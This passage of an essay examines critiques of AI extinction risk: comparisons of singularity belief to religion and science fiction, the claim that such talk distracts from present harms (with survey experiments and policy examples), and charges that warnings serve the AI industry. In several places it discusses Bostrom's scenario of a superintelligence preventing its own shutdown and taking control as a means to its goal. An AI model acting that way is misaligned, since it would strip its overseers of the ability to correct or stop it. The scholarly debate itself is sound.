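Floridi also says that the belief is irrefutable, like all views based on faith. Waiting cannot refute a prediction that something will happen "one day", but such a prediction can still be true. A large asteroid, for example, will almost certainly hit the Earth one day. Believers who name a date can be refuted, and some have been. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he expected the singularity by 2023 (Leroux and Larivée, 2025, *Les promesses de la singularité technologique*). Floridi joked that Singularitarians choose dates so distant that they won't be around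 when the predictions turn out to be wrong, but Kurzweil's date for true AI is now only three years away.

Floridi criticized the opposite church, the "AItheists", almost as harshly. They argue that AI is only computers, which only manipulate symbols and so cannot think. They conclude that real AI does not exist and so cannot cause problems. Floridi replied that AItheists keep changing their list of what computers cannot do, and that machines were transforming work, friendship and war without thinking. Searle, his main example of an AItheist, had reviewed one of Floridi's books and accused him of believing in true AI. Floridi protested that he agreed with much of what Searle said.

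Floridi's reply to the AItheists is a good one, but it also means he cannot rule out a much larger disaster just because machines do not think. He needs another reason, and comparing belief in superintelligence to religion does not give him one.

### Ganascia's myth

Ganascia (2017) made the case to French readers in *Le mythe de la singularité*. The book's publisher presented the singularity as a "new millenarianism", after the old belief that a perfect age is about to begin. The term covers both those who fear that machines will push humanity aside and those who hope to live forever by uploading their minds. Ben-Ari (2017), in a reader's blog post titled *The pseudo-scientific vision of the evolution*, was struck by the book's parallel with monotheistic religions and their faith in a better world.

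Critics including Ganascia have also compared the singularity to gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements whose followers typically saw the material world as a prison and hoped to escape it through special knowledge. In *Is transhumanism a form of gnosis?*, Deprez considers whether the comparison fits transhumanism, the movement that wants to overcome human biological limits through technology. He complains that critics often use the label without explaining it. He thinks it is right to see transhumanism in religious terms but hard to call it gnostic, and suggests that it may be closer to the ideas of Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who expected a new spiritual age within history. Whether transhumanists resemble gnostics has no bearing on what machines will be able to do.

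Other objections concern the science. Leroux and Larivée, psychologists in Montreal who base much of their article on Ganascia's book, see a paradox in the singularity because its supporters assume that Moore's law will continue smoothly, then predict a sudden break in history. But smooth growth in one thing can cause a sudden change in another, as when water on a stove warms steadily and then boils. The assumption that Moore's law will continue is harder to defend. In 2022, as Leroux and Larivée recount, the head of Nvidia declared the law dead and the head of Intel declared it alive within days of each other, while both were launching new chips.

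Leroux and Larivée also argue that the singularity fails the philosopher Karl Popper's test for a scientific theory, which is that some possible observation could refute it. They say believers disagree so much about its form and date that nothing could count against it. But each forecast can fail, and disagreement among forecasters shows only that most of them are wrong. Leroux and Larivée complain that believers rarely mention nuclear war, but Chalmers lists it among the things that could prevent a singularity.

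They cite Ganascia for the claim that a machine that finds cancer on an X-ray produces no knowledge and only processes what people already know. A year later, Ganascia gave a different description, which has held up much better. In an article for The UNESCO Courier's *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), he wrote that machine learning was automatically constructing knowledge from huge masses of data, and that computers were proving theorems or helping to prove them.

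In the same article, Ganascia says that the idea of machines competing with humans owes more to science fiction than to experiments. But he also explains that the founders of AI began in 1956 with the conjecture that people could describe every cognitive function, including scientific discovery and artistic creativity, precisely enough to program a computer to reproduce it. After more than sixty years, he writes, nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture, and it remained "both open and full of potential". If the conjecture is open, so is the question of whether machines can match people, and "myth" is too strong a word.

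In 1958 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The prediction looked foolish in 1965, when a ten-year-old beat a computer. It came true 29 years late, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

Ganascia argues that machines do not threaten our existence, because they have no will of their own and remain subject to the objectives we give them. But Bostrom worried about exactly this kind of machine, one that pursues only the objective it was given.

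### HAL 9000 in Bostrom's book

Yorick Wilks, a British computer scientist known for his work on language, blamed science fiction more than religion. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London, Wilks (2019) argued that science fiction had helped motivate Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. His best evidence was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. HAL is the only machine of its kind on the ship, is good at everything, and has a fixed goal unknown to the crew. Wilks found it hard not to see HAL behind Bostrom's scenario, although Bostrom mentions no science fiction at that point.

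Superintelligence does resemble science fiction, but the idea may also have influenced science fiction. Good published his paper on ultraintelligent machines three years before *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out, and Floridi notes that he was a consultant on the film. Good didn't object to the association, and his famous paragraph ends with the remark that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

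Wilks suggested that readers of a frightening article about AI should first ask whether its author knows the technology, ideally from hands-on experience. An author who doesn't may be no better a guide than H. G. Wells or Jules Verne, "who were often wrong, though sometimes right". Bostrom does badly on this test, but Russell passes it, and so do Hinton and Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind today's systems and signed the extinction statement in 2023.

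Wilks had read Bostrom closely, and some of his objections have nothing to do with HAL. Bostrom thought that IBM's Watson would become at least weakly superintelligent if it were given the contents of the Library of Congress. Wilks, who knew this kind of program well, replied that Watson used shallow techniques, understood none of its texts, and won Jeopardy largely because it could press the button faster than a person. He also dismissed Bostrom's formula for the growth of intelligence as decoration, perhaps modelled on Ohm's law for electric current.

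He asked why a superintelligence that could override its programming would keep its goals fixed, and why several superintelligences would not cooperate. Häggström answers the first question by arguing that a machine would judge any new goal by its old one. The second question is harder for Bostrom, because his scenario has a single machine in charge. But even if the machines cooperated with each other, they might not cooperate with us.

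Wilks's most hopeful argument was that humans have generally worshipped their creator, so a superintelligence might feel the same way about humanity, even if it knew we were less intelligent. This assumes that the machine would have a human emotion. People also don't revere whatever made them. Natural selection made us and shaped us to leave descendants, but we use contraception to limit how many we have.

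### Apocalypse in the Garden of Eden

Scholars of religion have examined the resemblance more carefully, and mostly without using it as an insult. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, summarise Robert Geraci's research on what he calls "Apocalyptic AI". Geraci, an American professor of religious studies, compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with Jewish and Christian texts such as the Book of Revelation. He found the same structure in both:

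- The world is divided in two, into mind and body or software and hardware.
- People are unhappy on the biological side, because brains learn slowly and bodies die.
- A glorious new world will replace this one.
- People will enter it in a new form, in this case by uploading their minds into machines.

Even the order of events is similar. In Revelation, Jesus reigns on Earth for a thousand years before the world's final destruction and the creation of a New Jerusalem. In Apocalyptic AI, technology first produces a paradise on Earth and later ends biological life.

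The symposium grew out of a conference in Bedford, England, in April 2018. The organisers held it in a marquee on the lawn of the Panacea Society, a religious community whose members had believed they lived on the site of the Garden of Eden. Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI, argued there that anxiety lies behind both hope for AI and fear of it. That would help explain why predictions of immortality and extinction often come from the same circles.

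At Cambridge, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal study stories about AI. In Cambridge Alumni Magazine's *Always on my mind*, Cave says we tend to project agency onto machines, partly because the thousands of hours of human work behind them are hidden. Dihal says ideas about the singularity vary with culture. Japan, with its ageing population, has a tradition of imagining AI as a helper or carer. Westerners imagine something like the Terminator, but the weapons people are actually developing include drones that look like toys.

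Dihal's example shows how a story can make people look for the wrong danger. It does not show that there is no danger, since a machine that could kill everyone would be as dangerous in Japan as in California.

### What an idea's origin can show

H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932, and the following year he conceived of the nuclear chain reaction that made such bombs possible. The idea did appear in Wells's fiction, but anyone who had dismissed it for that reason would have been wrong about whether the bomb would work.

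A colleague once told Floridi that we should take the singularity seriously because people used to think flying was impossible. Floridi answered that the same reasoning would show that people might become immortal. He was right, and the argument that something will not happen because it appears in science fiction fails in the same way, since it would also have ruled out submarines and Moon landings.

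But a belief's origins do matter when the only evidence for it is that someone holds it. If you think there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is coming and then learn that an expert expects it, how much you should change your estimate depends on how likely the expert would be to expect it even if it weren't coming.

| | Chance the expert expects it if it is coming | Chance the expert expects it if it is not | Your new estimate |
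|---|---|---|---|
| The expert mostly follows the evidence | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Stories have also influenced the expert | 60% | 50% | 12% |

These numbers are invented, but the argument doesn't depend on them. If films and hopes of immortality make people likely to expect superintelligence whether or not it is coming, their expectations are very weak evidence that it is. This is a good reason to give less weight to surveys such as Müller and Bostrom's, but not to lower the estimate below the original 10%, unless stories make people more likely to believe in superintelligence when it is not coming than when it is.

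Stories may have had an influence. Kyrou (2018), in *Les imaginaires de l’intelligence artificielle*, cites the French government's Villani report, which found AI research inseparable from the fears and fantasies of literature and film. But stories can also discourage belief in superintelligence, because someone who associates it with bad films may be too embarrassed to examine the argument for it.

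An argument's soundness does not depend on its author's motives. Even if Bostrom had taken every idea from HAL, readers could still check whether a machine with a harmless-sounding goal would have reason to prevent its own shutdown.

### Kurzweil's forecasts and Bostrom's argument

The religious comparison fits some believers much better than others.

| | Kurzweil | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | The singularity is coming | A superintelligence would be very dangerous if its goals were wrong |
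| Date | 2029 for true AI, 2045 for the singularity | No fixed date |
| Main support | Exponential progress in technology | Orthogonality and instrumental convergence |
| Expected ending | People merge with machines and escape death | Possible extinction, unless people solve the control problem first |

Kurzweil predicts a good outcome and gives a timetable for it, and Geraci's four-part pattern fits him closely. Floridi also noticed that forecasters often choose round numbers such as 5, 50 or 100 years, and suspected that these choices reflect our habit of counting in tens. Bostrom does not promise salvation. He argues that the outcome depends on whether people solve a technical problem in time, and that they may fail to do so.

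This division has exceptions. Bostrom's case was not purely conditional, because he also thought superintelligence was likely enough to need work now. Some people who warn about AI also hope for a kind of heaven. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of a book by Adam Becker, describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who influenced Bostrom, looked forward to perfect health and immortality. But one can reject those hopes and still accept the warning.

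In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, renewed the charge against both Kurzweil and Bostrom. He argues that what he calls "speculative AI" mixes science fiction, religiosity and "intellectual charlatanism". He reasonably points out that science fiction can make certain ideas so familiar to engineers that they neglect the alternatives. He also objects that Russell and Tegmark write as if all humans had compatible interests. This is a real gap in any plan to give machines "human values", but it makes the problem of control harder without making it less urgent.

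In Bostrom's account, taking control is only a means for a machine to reach some other goal. Grba's main objection to Bostrom misses this. He sees no reason why software with a preset goal would come up with the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose, but that idea belongs to films and Bostrom does not claim it.

Floridi also mostly answers the film version. To explain what he means by true AI, he lists characters from *Metropolis*, *Star Wars*, *The Matrix* and other films. He describes the danger as machines that might enslave us or behave like Skynet, the murderous network in *Terminator*. In 2022 he mentions Bostrom's and Russell's books only in a footnote, which recommends a review that explains their limits. He doesn't discuss orthogonality or instrumental convergence in either text.

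Floridi had some excuse for answering the film version of AI catastrophe, since most of the public had heard that version and someone had to answer it. But he concluded that "any apocalyptic vision of AI can be disregarded", and he could not establish that by answering only the silliest ones.

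## Did talk of extinction draw attention away from present harms?

The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk from AI takes attention or resources away from harms AI already causes. Someone who thinks superintelligence is possible can still make this argument. Unlike the comparisons with religion and science fiction, it is a claim about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it.

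### Nordmann's "if and then"

An earlier version of the argument appeared in debates about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at close to the scale of single molecules. Some enthusiasts expected nanotechnology to lead to brain implants, greatly enhanced minds and even immortality, and ethicists had begun to debate who should have a right to them. In *If and Then* (2007), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, objected to the whole debate because he thought it depended on a trick with the word "if".

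Nordmann argued that enthusiasts for research on ageing treated a possibility as inevitable, so that "an imagined future overwhelms the present". He accepted that if science could one day stop people ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. But he found enthusiasts moving from this to the claim that anyone who doubts the research is already complicit in murder, although nobody had learned anything new about ageing in between.

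Nordmann thought this did harm because ethical concern is scarce, and people should not squander it on incredible futures, least of all when current developments need it. He blamed opponents as well as enthusiasts, since a philosopher who argues at length against engineered immortality also treats it as something on its way. Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the warning against "speculative ethics" in *Mind the gap revisited*, published in *Nature Nanotechnology*. Armin Grunwald, who also writes on the philosophy of technology, defended a place for speculation as long as those who speculate clarify what kind of knowledge they rely on, but he agreed that it is not applied ethics.

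Bostrom, one of Nordmann's targets, had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption that could be wrong, so people should consider the possibility that intelligent machines will exist within 50 years. Nordmann thought Bostrom wanted people to take something seriously merely because they could not rule it out. He compared this argument to that of creationists who want equal standing because biologists cannot offer absolute proof of evolution. But Bostrom had only asked readers to consider the possibility, and less than twenty years later nobody could sensibly plan for 2050 without considering human-level AI.

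Nordmann did not want people to ignore the future altogether. He approved of how they had responded to global warming, though he doubted they were doing enough about it. They first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it, and he noted that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

By Nordmann's standard, the case for worrying about superintelligence was weak in 2007 because it assumed breakthroughs that nobody had made. It is much stronger now that researchers can measure how quickly AI is improving and study incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face. The standard also favours research on keeping control of AI systems, which resembles efforts to slow warming, over debate about the rights of uploaded minds, which is closer to an ethics of life under water.

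### Safe water and "Hollywood scenarios"

Winfield made a similar complaint in 2014, writing that worrying unnecessarily about the singularity risked "taking our eyes off other risks", such as climate change and bioterrorism.

Floridi was harsher. He had once found believers in the singularity merely funny, but by 2022 he thought their views "irresponsibly distracting" and a "rich-world preoccupation". He cited a 2019 report by UNICEF and the World Health Organization on how many people lacked basic services:

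- 2.2 billion had no safely managed drinking water.
- 4.2 billion had no safely managed sanitation.
- 3 billion had no basic handwashing facilities.

Floridi thought it immoral to speculate about "Hollywood scenarios" when so many people were in that position. He also used Musk's phrase "our biggest existential threat" against him, applying it to climate change.

These figures are a good reason to care about water, but they do not show that anyone lacked it because other people were worrying about superintelligence. Superintelligence is a distraction only if the people who worry about it would otherwise have done something more useful, and neither Winfield nor Floridi offers evidence of that.

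### The complaint in 2023

By 2023 the critics' worry had usually narrowed to the neglect of problems caused by AI itself, such as biased hiring software. They were increasingly concerned that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from these problems.

In May, after Hinton left Google and warned about the dangers of AI, Oxford Internet Institute professors Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied on the university's website. In *No need to wait for the future*, they wrote that dwelling on imagined catastrophes "diverts attention from real ethical dangers posed now by AI", and they denied that AI was on a path to surpassing human intelligence.

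Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* collected comments from ten academics at British institutions, and three of them called the subject a distraction. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist in Sheffield, said that looking for risks that might never exist "distracts from the fundamental problems". Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that the subject drew attention away from the erosion of democracy. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute made the argument in the most detail, saying that talk of superintelligence makes people hold AI responsible instead of the organisations that develop it, and that this was especially dangerous while governments were working on new rules.

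Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London and Tony Cohn of Leeds put present problems first, but did not say that concern about later ones made the present ones worse. Liakata wanted people to discuss and reduce the risk of extinction, but to give the highest priority to human misuse of AI. Cohn thought AGI was not imminent, but said that the time to start planning for much more powerful systems was "certainly now", as with disease and nuclear war.

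According to Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Bryson called existential risk a "fantasy" that distracts from "real issues" and suggested that the statement was really meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist in Umeå, Sweden, and five colleagues had already answered the pause letter with *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* (Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues, 2023), which recommended multidisciplinary research and AI governance instead.

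### The argument step by step

The critics mostly made their case in interviews and short comments, so they rarely explained how talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct the argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, drawing on an editorial in *Nature*, a blog post by Thorstad and a report of critics' remarks. Most of the seven researchers work in Belgium, and one of them, Risto Uuk, is employed by the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

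They reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it helps AI companies steer discussion towards the future, and it leads politicians to legislate about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from real harms that AI causes today.
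3. So it distracts from those harms.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can support work on both kinds of problem |
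| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly; academics, politicians and others also take part | Probably not; executives already had power and money | Lobbying for self-regulation could |
| Companies steer discussion to the future | Little evidence | Companies seem to use other strategies | Yes, if they also play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate about future AI | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

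In their best example, California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said it overlooked the dangers of smaller, specialised systems. President Biden's executive order on AI likewise covered bias, fraud and job losses.

They point out that in 2024 Google's chief executive called biased images from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. A company that wanted people to think only about the distant future would be unlikely to do this. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks, which suggests the company was trying to keep all its risks quiet.

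Swoboda and colleagues reject the second premise too, because attention is not always zero-sum. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, money spent on cleaning up training data to reduce bias might do nothing to prevent extinction. They conclude that the claims of distraction are "largely unsupported".

That verdict seems fair for the argument Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, but the European critics mostly made a simpler one. Nordmann's version doesn't involve executives or investors, only the idea that ethical concern is limited, so whatever one subject gets, another loses. Swoboda and colleagues address this argument only briefly, under the second premise. Their evidence also consists largely of examples, and one governor's veto cannot show how much attention lawmakers elsewhere gave to each problem.

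### Is attention a fixed quantity?

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why talk of extinction might not draw attention away from present harms. The two might compete for a fixed amount of attention, but talk of extinction might also make people more interested in the dangers of AI generally, and some of that interest could extend to present harms.

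One can put his point in a formula. Suppose that each additional newspaper article about extinction changes the total number of articles about AI's dangers by k. Then:

change in articles about present harms = (k − 1) × change in articles about extinction

If the total number of articles on extinction and present harms is fixed, ten more about extinction mean ten fewer about present harms. If the total grows by ten, present harms lose no coverage, and if it grows by fifteen, they gain five articles. Nordmann's premise that concern is scarce amounts to assuming that the total grows by well below ten. Häggström, who sympathizes with the people who worry about extinction, says that how much the total grows is an empirical question nobody has settled.

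He had expected each side to accuse the other of taking all the attention, but he found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from people who work on present harms. On the other side, Hinton, for example, thinks that being replaced by smarter machines is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but says people urgently need to confront those problems too.

### Reading headlines about extinction

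The best direct evidence comes from two political scientists in Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, that May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

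Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short opening text. The second read about AI's immediate harms, the third read about its benefits, and the fourth, a control group, read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

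If talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, those who read about it should rate immediate harms lower. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed ratings, in points on each scale.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
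| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people take existential harm more seriously and mostly did not reduce concern about immediate harm. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, enough that some results would look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two effects on existential harm and the +0.18 effect in Study 1 were statistically significant. In every group, people still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm.

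The −0.42 is the only result that fits the distraction argument, and it only just missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce it, but judging by its P value, that study is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which could easily be chance. The experiments are evidence against a large effect on readers but do not rule out a very small one.

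The ratings also don't show how people would divide limited time or money among the dangers, since a participant can give every danger the highest rating. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and to say which policies they supported, but used the ratings to test the distraction argument. The experiments also tested the effect of five headlines, not of months of news coverage.

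Other studies have had broadly similar results. Häggström describes an earlier experiment by Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety gave more support to work on present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people because campaigns about extinction had not produced lasting public action. They concluded that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, extinction competes poorly with present harms for the public's attention, and people who fear extinction would do well to talk about those harms too.

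### Governments, funders and newspapers

Gilardi concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". This is reasonable advice for the public, but Aitken was worried about regulators. A minister or a grant committee has a limited budget and limited meeting time, so choosing one topic can push out another even if everybody in the room cares about both.

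There is less evidence about institutions. Häggström summarises a study by Grunewald (not the philosopher Grunwald) of what happened after the two public statements of 2023. Most of the study's measures of attention and funding suggested that work on present harms gained substantially during the rest of that year. According to Swoboda and colleagues, Google searches for AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations in the field continued to receive funding.

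The effect of talk about extinction is hard to isolate because ChatGPT was making everything to do with AI more prominent at the same time. Suppose that funding for work on present harms rose from €100 million to €130 million in a year, but would have reached €150 million if nobody had mentioned extinction. Talk of extinction would then have cost the field €20 million, even though funding grew. If funding would otherwise have reached only €120 million, talk of extinction would have added €10 million. Grunewald's figures cannot distinguish between these cases, though they make it hard to believe that talk of extinction left present harms with nothing.

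The clearest case of a government putting extinction first is the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Swoboda and colleagues defend the choice by comparing it with climate summits, which focus on warming rather than habitat loss. The comparison is fair, but the hours spent on extinction could not be spent on bias. However, if Britain would not have held an AI summit without the fear of catastrophe, the summit did not displace a meeting about bias.

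Some lawmakers accepted the critics' advice. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. The Lords committee did not rule out catastrophe but gave priority to dangers such as cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation.

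The critics' case may be strongest on news coverage. Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support the view that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the wonderful stories in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books make the subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk. This is a good explanation of why extinction might get more coverage than its importance deserves, but showing that coverage of present harms fell as a result would require a comparison over time.

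*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review published in September, treats the Zurich experiments as evidence that talk of extinction does not distract individuals from present harms, but considers the questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention open. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. To test this, someone could compare how particular funders and parliamentary committees divided their money and time before and after 2023, ideally across countries where extinction received different amounts of attention.

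### Does the argument prove too much?

If the fact that 2.2 billion people lack safe drinking water is a reason to stop discussing superintelligence, it is also a reason to stop discussing most of AI ethics. Biased hiring software does real harm, but it would be hard to argue that it does as much as dirty water or climate change. The argument would apply even more strongly to Floridi's own subject, the philosophy of information.

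*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats the charge that extinction is a rich-world worry, and accuses people who fear it of ignoring actual suffering. But it adds that the usual concern with immediate harms does not adequately describe what AI could do to poorer countries either.

An AI ethicist could sensibly answer that not everyone can work on water, and that people do the most good with the skills they have. But a mathematician who works on controlling superintelligence can give the same answer.

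A better defence of the distraction argument is that biased software certainly exists, while superintelligence may never arrive. But the argument then depends on how plausible superintelligence is. Häggström makes this point about the American critic Meredith Whittaker, who called existential risk from AI a "ghost story". If she is right, people should work on something else, whether or not discussing the risk takes attention from other problems. If she is wrong, ignoring the risk would be a mistake even if discussing it took some attention from them. Mittelstadt and Wachter also assumed the risk was not real when they described future AI catastrophes as imagined.

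Huw Price, a philosopher who helped to found CSER, argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that even a small chance of catastrophe can be worth preparing for. He is responding to the Nature editorial that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". His example is the space shuttle. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing one, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals in cold weather, and the Challenger exploded, killing all seven people on board.

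Price suggests a limit on AI risk at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside would therefore have to be extremely sure that it falls below that limit, and he doubts that Nature's editors were.

Price's principle works well against people who wanted the conversation to stop. It is less helpful for deciding how much to spend, because a risk can be too serious to ignore and still get too large a share of the money. Critics can still make the more modest argument that a particular funder, newspaper or government gave extinction too much money or attention and present harms too little. They could well be right in some cases, but they would need figures for each one.

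Floridi ended his 2022 article with Virgil's advice to Dante to look at certain souls and pass by without speaking of them, although he had by then been writing about the Singularitarians for seven years.

### Proposals to join the two concerns

Some researchers in Europe said well before 2023 that the quarrel was unnecessary. In 2019 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge published a short article on bridging near-term and long-term concerns about AI. Price quotes their main reason, that technology can show "strong path dependence", so decisions people make now may limit their choices later. For example, a government that gives inspectors the right to examine hiring software will already have inspectors and legal powers when it needs to examine something more dangerous. If it lets companies keep such systems secret, it may find that hard to reverse.

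In 2020 Carina Prunkl, who later worked with Swoboda, and Jess Whittlestone argued that "near-term" and "long-term" were poor labels because each combines separate questions about how advanced the AI is and how distant, certain and extreme its effects are. These can vary independently. For example, carbon emissions from today's data centres come from existing technology, but their effects on the climate will last for centuries. Häggström wants to drop the labels because many leading experts now think that AI capable of threatening human control could arrive within a few years, which makes "long-term" a confusing description.

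Sætra and Danaher, who work in Norway and Ireland, borrow their solution from risk management. A chemical company has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for a future in which its business may no longer be viable. A competent board would place both risks on a chart by likelihood and impact rather than dismiss one as a distraction from the other. It would then decide whether to tolerate each risk, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it.

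One chart, meant only as an illustration, shows runaway AI as unlikely but enormous in impact, and bias as extremely likely but smaller in impact. Under the accompanying principle of proportionality, effort should match the risk. The chart cannot settle how likely runaway AI is, which is much of what the two sides disagree about. But using it would require people to state their estimates, so a critic could argue that an estimate is too high instead of objecting to the discussion itself.

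Both sides worry about some of the same dangers. Winfield named bioterrorism as a risk that fear of the singularity might make people forget. Swoboda and colleagues list the use of AI to make biological weapons as one of two main ways AI might cause extinction, so someone who works on preventing bioterrorism need not choose between the two concerns.

Sætra and Danaher do not expect everyone to accept their approach. Emily Bender, who co-wrote the "stochastic parrots" paper, has said that people who worry about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Other critics object to the politics behind the worry, and agreeing on a chart would not change their minds. Even so, Sætra and Danaher see a slim chance that these critics would cooperate on a few measures that both sides want, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

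## Was the talk of extinction advertising for the AI industry?

Several critics thought that talk of extinction benefited the companies building AI, as well as distracting people. The charge that it benefited them has three versions, and each leads to a different prediction.

| Charge | What one would expect if it were true |
|---|---|
| Warnings advertise the product's power | Warnings come mainly from people with AI to sell |
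| Warnings help large companies shape regulation | Companies use the danger of extinction to win rules that suit them |
| The people who warn are insincere | They do not act on the warning when that would cost them something |

None of these charges implies the others. A dentist who says you need a crown makes money from the crown, but may sincerely believe you need it and may be right.

### From believers to hypocrites

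In 2015 Floridi aimed his remark about "abundant financial reasons" at Schmidt's forecast about the Turing test, made while Google was buying one AI company after another. Floridi was suspicious of people who promised that true AI was near, but he liked to believe that those who feared it felt a "sincere sense of apocalyptic urgency". He also disclosed that he sat on a Google advisory council on the right to be forgotten.

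After ChatGPT came out, Floridi changed his mind about the people who warned of AI's dangers. In an interview he said that the earlier ones had believed what they said, but that the people now spreading the story made money from AI or ran big laboratories. He called them hypocritical and asked whether anyone who really believed in such a danger would not simply stop. His example was Musk, who signed the pause letter and then, within days by Floridi's account, started buying the technology for an AI company of his own. Musk had in fact incorporated the company about two weeks before the date on the letter.

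Musk, for example, had a conflict of interest. A six-month halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would not have held back his new company, which had no such system, and would have given it time to catch up. But Musk had been giving much the same warning since 2014, so the company cannot explain why he began.

### Tafani, Alombert and O'Sullivan

Other European critics focused less on individual hypocrites than on how an industry shapes what people think. In *What's wrong with "AI ethics" narratives*, Tafani (2022), a philosopher in Pisa, argued that technology companies were copying the tobacco industry by funding research whose questions and tone suited them. Tafani called one result "cultural capture", in which lobbyists can persuade regulators to see the subject as the industry does, as well as winning them over with rewards.

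Tafani argues that companies turn questions of justice into technical puzzles. A bank using software to set interest rates might charge someone a very high rate because they buy the same brand of beer as people who defaulted on loans. Tafani thinks nobody should use software for such decisions, whereas company-funded researchers look for ways to make it fairer. She mocks the debate about whom a self-driving car should run over, comparing it to owning a dishwasher that keeps flooding the house and developing an ethics of dishwashers so that the machine can choose whose room to flood.

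Extinction plays only a small part in Tafani's argument. She compares longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a leading moral priority, to a pickpocket who points into the distance while taking your wallet. But her main target is company-funded AI ethics, which is much closer to the critics' own field. She even mocks slogans about "the green and the blue", the title of one of Floridi's books. If company money discredits a subject, it discredits research on fair algorithms at least as much as research on extinction.

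Alombert, in *L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être collective ?*, a 2025 French essay, criticises the industry's metaphors, such as "machine learning", for attributing mental abilities to products. She thinks these metaphors serve Silicon Valley's companies, and finds the same mythology in the pause letter's talk of digital minds. She cites a 1980 lecture by the philosopher Georges Canguilhem, who said that scientists had used such metaphors legitimately as models, but that advertisers then took them over and the metaphors helped to hide the people who make decisions "behind the anonymity of the machine".

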